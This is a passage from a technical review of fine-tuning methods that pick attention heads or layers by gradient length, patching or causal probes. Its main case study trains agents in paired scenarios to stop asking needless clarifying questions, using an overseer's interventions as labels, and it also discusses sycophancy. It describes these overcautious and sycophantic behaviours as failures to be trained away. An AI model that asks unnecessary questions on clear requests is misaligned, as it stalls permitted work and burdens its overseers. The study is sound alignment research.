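A more direct way to choose heads for training is to measure how strongly the training objective would change them. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, rank each head by the length of the loss gradient for its weights before training starts. They show that if only a set of heads S can change, very small gradient steps initially lower the loss at a rate equal to

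the sum over heads in S of (gradient length)²

Suppose four heads have gradients of length 4, 2, 2 and 1. Training the first two initially lowers the loss at a rate of 16 + 4 = 20, and training the last two lowers it at a rate of 4 + 1 = 5. Choosing the heads with the longest gradients therefore lowers the loss fastest at first. This may not give the best final result, but Shi and colleagues prove that the ranking stays informative if the gradients do not change too quickly.

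Unlike a patching score, the gradient depends on the input that training can use, even when that input is the same on both prompts.

Shi and colleagues tested the ranking with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to answer and training reinforces the attempts that score well. They trained the top half of the heads, the bottom half or a random half in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. For mathematics, instruction following and coding, they tested each model both on questions like those used in training and on a different set, which gave 12 comparisons. The average scores, calculated from their results, were:

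| Heads trained | Average score (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | – |
| Bottom half | 48.8 | 3.0 |
| Random half | 50.5 | 4.7 |
| Top half | 53.4 | 7.5 |

The top half beat the bottom half in all 12 comparisons and the random half in nine. The three exceptions were all in the smaller model and included both mathematics tests. Random heads produced 63% of the top half's gain on average, or about 78% without one coding test on which they did very poorly.

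A random half shares about half of its heads with the top half, so the bottom half is the clearer comparison. The sycophancy study has no comparable control using the lowest-ranked heads. The gap between the top and bottom halves generally remained when Shi and colleagues tried other learning rates, which makes it less likely that the bottom heads did worse only because their smaller gradients required a higher rate.

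They also compared their ranking with another team's results from training one layer at a time, using five layers in each of three Qwen3 models. The order matched exactly in the 4-billion-parameter model and only partly in the other two, with rank correlations of about 0.6 and 0.7. Five layers is a very small sample, but the comparison directly tests whether a score predicts where training works. Such a test is still missing for path patching and sycophancy.

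### Training signals compared with patching

The main studies differ in more than how they chose the heads.

| Study | Heads chosen by | What training changed | Control | Did chosen heads do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Veitch | Probe accuracy | Output weights, with a rank-one update | Random sets of 16 heads, and 24 single heads | Not in written answers; slightly in multiple choice |
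| *LoFiT* | Learned scaling | A constant added to each head's output | Random heads, and heads chosen for other tasks | In 8 of 9 comparisons |
| Chintam and colleagues | Patching and related causal methods | The heads' own weights | 10 random heads, with located heads excluded | On 2 of 3 bias measures |
| Shi and colleagues | Gradient length | The heads' own weights | A random half and the bottom half | In 9 of 12 comparisons with the random half |

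Heads chosen by a training signal have outperformed random heads across more models and tasks than heads chosen by patching have. Their advantage is more consistent but not clearly larger. Patching had its best result on CrowS-Pairs, where editing random heads gave no improvement. For the scaling method, random heads came close to the chosen ones on two of its three tasks. Far fewer trials have compared patching with a random control, so its mixed record may partly reflect a lack of tests.

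Heads selected with a training signal can also perform worse than random ones. *LoFiT* selects heads by scaling their outputs and then trains vectors for the selected heads. When the *LoFiT* researchers instead used those vectors to select the heads, the result on TruthfulQA was worse than with scaling, and in Llama 2-13B it was 14 points worse than with random heads. They suspect that scaling helps to prevent overfitting during selection because it can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) nevertheless criticizes *LoFiT* for selecting heads with one kind of change and training another, and proposes learning the selection and the edit together.

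None of these studies trained both heads chosen by patching and heads chosen by gradient length on the same examples. Researchers could make this comparison for GPT-2 by extending Chintam and colleagues' experiment to also train the ten heads with the longest gradients on the same balanced text.

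## Tuning only the causal layers against tuning all layers

Researchers can test a localization directly by training one set of heads and then another, but they can also compare training at the located site with training everywhere. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, made this comparison in five models. They located the layers that determine whether a model asks a clarifying question, then trained one copy of each model in a band of layers around that site and another copy in all its layers. This behaviour poses a similar problem to sycophancy, because the model has to stop doing something in one situation and keep doing it in another.

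### Needless questions and their twins

The model plays an agent that receives a one-line task and a workspace with three items. It can act on an item or ask the user a question. The scenarios come in pairs whose prompts are identical up to the end of the instruction. The text after that makes the request ambiguous in one scenario and unambiguous in the other. In an invented example, the instruction is "Archive the red file". The model should archive the file if the workspace contains one red file, and ask which one if it contains two. Zavattari and colleagues studied the failure where the model asks even though the request is unambiguous.

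A rule-based overseer checks each reply and intervenes when the reply is wrong. The rest of the study uses these interventions as labels. An independent annotator agreed closely with the overseer on 60 episodes (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

A model qualified only if it asked needless questions on some requests and acted correctly on similar ones. Five of the thirteen candidates qualified. Of the other eight, three always asked, two almost never asked, and three gave too many replies in the wrong format.

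### One coordinate at one layer

For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to tell from the residual stream whether the model was about to ask a needless question or act. The probe's weights define a direction d, scaled to length 1. They then moved the residual stream h along this direction only:

h′ = h + (c − d · h)d

The shift sets the position along d to c and leaves everything at right angles to d unchanged. The researchers used two values for c. For example, if the average position is 4 when the model asks and 1 when it acts, the smaller shift sets c to 1, and the larger one goes 3 further, to −2. A flip means that the first token of an action becomes more probable than the first token of a question. The researchers chose the layer and the size of the shift using training episodes, then tested that choice once on new ones.

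| Model | Causal layer | Depth | Flips, larger shift | Flips, smaller shift | Flips, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28 of 36 | 78% | 97% | 20% | 0 of 74 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21 of 26 | 81% | 83% | 12% | 0 of 76 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 21 of 32 | 66% | 72% | 20% | 0 of 79 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 22 of 40 | 55% | 95% | 16% | 0 of 81 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 22 of 40 | 55% | 100% | 75% | 0 of 24 |

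The effect depended strongly on layer depth. In Qwen, the larger shift flipped 97% of needless questions at layer 28, 23% at layer 24 and none at layer 20. When Qwen generated full replies, 95% of them acted on the correct item.

The comparison with random directions is weaker than it looks. The researchers ran it only with the smaller shift, so it should be compared with flip rates of 12% to 75%, not 72% to 100%. Asking and acting also have nearly the same average position along a random direction, so the procedure barely moves the activation. The comparison therefore shows that the procedure alone does not cause flips, but not that a shift of equal length in a random direction would fail to cause them.

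A second, more demanding control used a "style" direction, which the researchers found by comparing activations when the system prompt told the model always to ask or never to ask. With the smaller shift, this direction flipped the decision on 5 of 74 questions in Qwen, compared with 15 for the probe's direction. In Gemma, it flipped all 76, compared with 9. The located layer in Gemma therefore strongly influences the decision, but the probe did not find the best direction to push it in.

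In four of the models, the needless questions did not seem to come from misreading the request. A separate ambiguity probe gave nearly the same reading whether the model asked a needless question or acted. In Qwen and Gemma, setting that reading to "strongly unambiguous" removed at most one question, so the models represented the relevant fact but their decision did not depend on it. Phi-4, by contrast, asked needless questions much less often, and tended to do so when the ambiguity probe was less certain.

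### Two adapters and one set of examples

Zavattari and colleagues then trained two LoRA adapters per model, one for only a band of layers around the causal site and one for all layers. In Qwen, the band was layers 24 to 31, and its adapter had 3.3 million trainable parameters, compared with 15 million for all layers. Both adapters were trained with the same hyperparameters and on the same data, which consisted of the overseer's corrections and, to preserve good behaviour, the model's own replies from episodes that needed no intervention.

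A trained model passed if it met four conditions set before the runs:

- The overseer intervened at most half as often.
- The burden on the overseer fell by at least half.
- The model asked at most 10 fewer legitimate questions out of about 100.
- Its score on a 50-item test of general ability fell by no more than 5 points.

Burden is (W + 2I) / N, where W is the number of episodes the overseer watches, I is the number of interventions and N is the total number of episodes. The overseer watches less often as the model continues to behave well, and returns to watching every episode after intervening.

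Except for Gemma, each model went through three runs, with new data collection, training and evaluation each time.

| Model | Causal band only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 runs pass | 0 of 3 pass; 11 to 14 legitimate questions lost |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 passes; the model never asks | 1 of 1 passes |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 pass; 12 to 15 legitimate questions lost | 3 of 3 pass |
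| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 pass; 51 to 92 legitimate questions lost | 2 of 3 pass; 15 legitimate questions lost in the other |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 passes; burden falls too little in the others | 3 of 3 pass |

In total, training the causal band passed in 4 of 13 runs and training all layers passed in 9 of 13. Localization clearly succeeded only on Qwen. Training the causal band reduced Qwen's burden by 84% to 86%, and training all layers reduced it by 78% to 86%. But after training in all layers, Qwen also began to repeat questions that the user had already answered. It did this in 9 to 15 of 100 episodes, while the original model rarely or never did.

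### Removing the behaviour too broadly

The localized adapters failed mostly because of side effects. Gemma's adapter eliminated needless questions, but also necessary ones. OLMo-3 met every condition except the one on legitimate questions. Training only the causal band could therefore suppress questions, but in these models it did not do so selectively.

Phi-4's result depends partly on how burden is calculated. In its first run, the original model led to 61 watched episodes and 10 interventions out of 200. Interventions count double, so the burden was (61 + 20) / 200 = 0.405. After localized training, total failures fell from 28 to 10, but the burden fell only 28%, to 0.290. Most of the burden came from watching, which declines slowly because the overseer needs time to regain trust. The second run narrowly missed two conditions, with a 49.5% reduction in burden and 11 lost questions, and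 the third passed.

The Qwen result also depends on the limit of 10 lost questions. Judging by the failures Zavattari and colleagues list, with a limit of 15, training all layers would have passed in every run and training the causal band would have passed in 7 of 13. The pass marks would then no longer separate the two methods in Qwen, though the repeated questions would still count against training all layers. The collapses in Gemma and Mistral-Nemo are too large to depend on the exact limit.

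To investigate Gemma's collapse, the researchers varied the number of layers in the tuned band. With three layers, the adapter could not learn the corrections. With 8 to 12, it learned never to ask clarifying questions. It needed 18 of the model's 26 layers to learn to ask when a request was ambiguous and act when it was not. For Qwen, three layers were too few, but eight of its 36 were enough.

When Ramnauth and Scassellati varied the amount of training data instead, they saw a similar order, with the model apparently learning a rule's action well before its condition. One of their behavioural rules was to ask for a recipient when the user requests an email without naming one. With two training examples per rule and adapters in all layers, the model followed such rules 96% of the time when they applied, but never held back when they did not apply. With 12 examples per rule, it held back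 in 94.7% of those cases.

Zavattari and colleagues also steered the model at the same causal site, without changing any weights. They shifted the activation only when one probe indicated that the request was unambiguous and another that the model was about to ask. In Gemma, this reduced the burden by 63% with the probe's direction and 89% with the style direction. Steering relied on the two probes to detect these conditions, whereas the adapter had to learn them.

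### Two rules for predicting the outcome

The causal test succeeded in all five models, so it did not account for why localized training worked in only one. Zavattari and colleagues looked for another measurement that could. After the first two models, they noticed that the probe's direction was nearly unrelated to the style direction in Qwen (cosine about 0.12) but overlapped with it in Gemma (about 0.52). They first proposed that localized training works when this cosine is low, reasoning that a narrow edit can change a decision cleanly only if the decision is separate from a general tendency to ask.

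OLMo-3 had the lowest cosine, 0.07, so the rule predicted that localized training would pass and that training all layers would fail by losing too many legitimate questions. In all three runs, localized training failed and training all layers passed.

In the researchers' first analysis, the causal effect in OLMo-3 peaked at 53% of the model's depth, compared with 78% to 81% in Qwen and Gemma. When the edited site is in the middle of the network, the layers after it might be able to undo the edit. The researchers therefore wrote a revised rule based on depth and tested this rule and the original one on the last two models. Both rules correctly predicted that localized training would fail in Mistral-Nemo. For Phi-4, the original rule predicted a pass, and the revised rule predicted that the model would lose too many legitimate questions. Both were wrong, because in the first run Phi-4 lost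 only nine such questions but missed the target for burden. The researchers did not fit a third rule to the same five models.

The later runs make the Phi-4 test look less decisive. The second run lost 11 legitimate questions, as the revised rule predicted, and the third passed, as the original rule predicted, so which rule survived would have depended on which run came first. OLMo-3 provides stronger evidence against the original rule. The evidence on depth is also uncertain, because the final procedure for choosing a site moved the OLMo-3 site from 53% to 66% depth, where the revised rule would have made no prediction.

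Zavattari and colleagues recorded these predictions only in their own notes, and for the first two models they did so minutes after training had started. They acknowledge that readers have only their word for the timing. Because the predictions did not come true, this is less of a concern for the rules than for the pass marks, where a slightly different limit on lost questions would have changed the result in Qwen.

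### Separating a smaller edit from a better site

The most important missing control is tuning a band of the same size elsewhere in the model. Without it, the smaller size of the edit alone could explain the results, as in the comparison of pinpoint tuning with full fine-tuning. Qwen might have done as well with any eight layers, and Gemma might have collapsed with any narrow band. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem in factual editing by testing edits of the same size at different layers.

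For OLMo-3, the trained band covered layers 13 to 20, so it also missed layer 21, the site in the table above that the final procedure selected. This probably matters little, because layers 17 to 21 all had strong effects, but it makes OLMo-3 a less direct test of the selected site.

Researchers could separate the explanations by training equally wide bands at several depths. To test the effect of parameter count separately, they could raise the rank of the adapters in the narrow band until the counts match, as Ramnauth and Scassellati did. Zavattari and colleagues' wider bands in Gemma added both layers and parameters, so either could have helped.

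In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used patching on other tasks to find a circuit, the set of connected components that a model relies on for a task, and trained only those components in Mistral-7B. They compared this with training the whole model and, as a control, with training the same number of random components, in the same proportions of attention and MLP weights. On arithmetic, training the circuit's 800 components was clearly better than training the whole model, but not substantially better than training 800 random ones. The researchers suggest that both of the restricted methods may have benefited from having fewer weights to optimize.

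Their unlearning results differed by task. When the model was trained to stop continuing patterns from earlier in the prompt, training everything scored 0.873, training random components scored 0.952 and training the circuit scored 0.955. Random components therefore gave 96% of the circuit's gain over training everything. For biological facts, the scores were 0.685, 0.716 and 0.736, so random components gave only 61% of the gain. If the Qwen result resembles the first task, most of the advantage of tuning only its causal layers came from training fewer layers, but nobody has tested this.

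Chen, Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to circuits changing during training. They measured larger shifts in attention components than in MLP components, so localization done before training may be less reliable for a task that depends on attention. Arithmetic results improved substantially when they instead trained the components of a circuit found after a first round of ordinary fine-tuning. Sycophancy heads may have the same problem, although most of the leading opinion heads in Llama-3.1-8B were the same before and after instruction tuning.

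Knowing where a fact is stored can be a poor guide to where to edit if one kind of edit works better for almost every fact. *Storage Is Not Strategy*, a 2026 study of unlearning, planted invented facts in known sets of weights in Qwen2.5-7B. Its method for finding the facts identified the right location in 17 of 18 pairs. But editing through LoRA worked better than editing the model's main weights for 35 of 36 facts, while editing wherever the fact was stored would have been the better choice for only 17 of the 36.

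### From clarifying questions to sycophancy

The most directly applicable result is that a strong causal effect, even one found in five models, did not guarantee a successful weight edit at the same site. Individual layers can also causally affect sycophancy. Wang and colleagues replaced the activation at one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its value from a prompt without the user's opinion, and sycophancy fell by 36%. The reverse replacement raised it to 47%. Researchers could therefore compare training a band of layers around this one, an equally wide band elsewhere, and all layers, using the same examples.

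The kind of failure could also carry over, since a model that never asks for clarification resembles one that never accepts a correction. In four of the five models, narrow training passed less often than training all layers, mostly because of side effects. This runs against the hope that pinpoint tuning would limit side effects by training fewer components.

However, the failures from tuning narrow layer bands do not show how sycophancy heads would respond to training. A band includes every head and MLP layer at neighbouring depths, while sycophancy heads are selected individually and may lie far apart. The localization methods also differ, since Zavattari and colleagues intervened on the residual stream instead of patching single heads.

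The two behaviours also require different information. The clarification tasks are much simpler than most real requests, and the prompt contains everything the model needs to decide whether to ask. To decide whether to accept a correction, however, a model often has to know the answer. An edit could therefore fail because the model lacks that knowledge, no matter which weights were trained.
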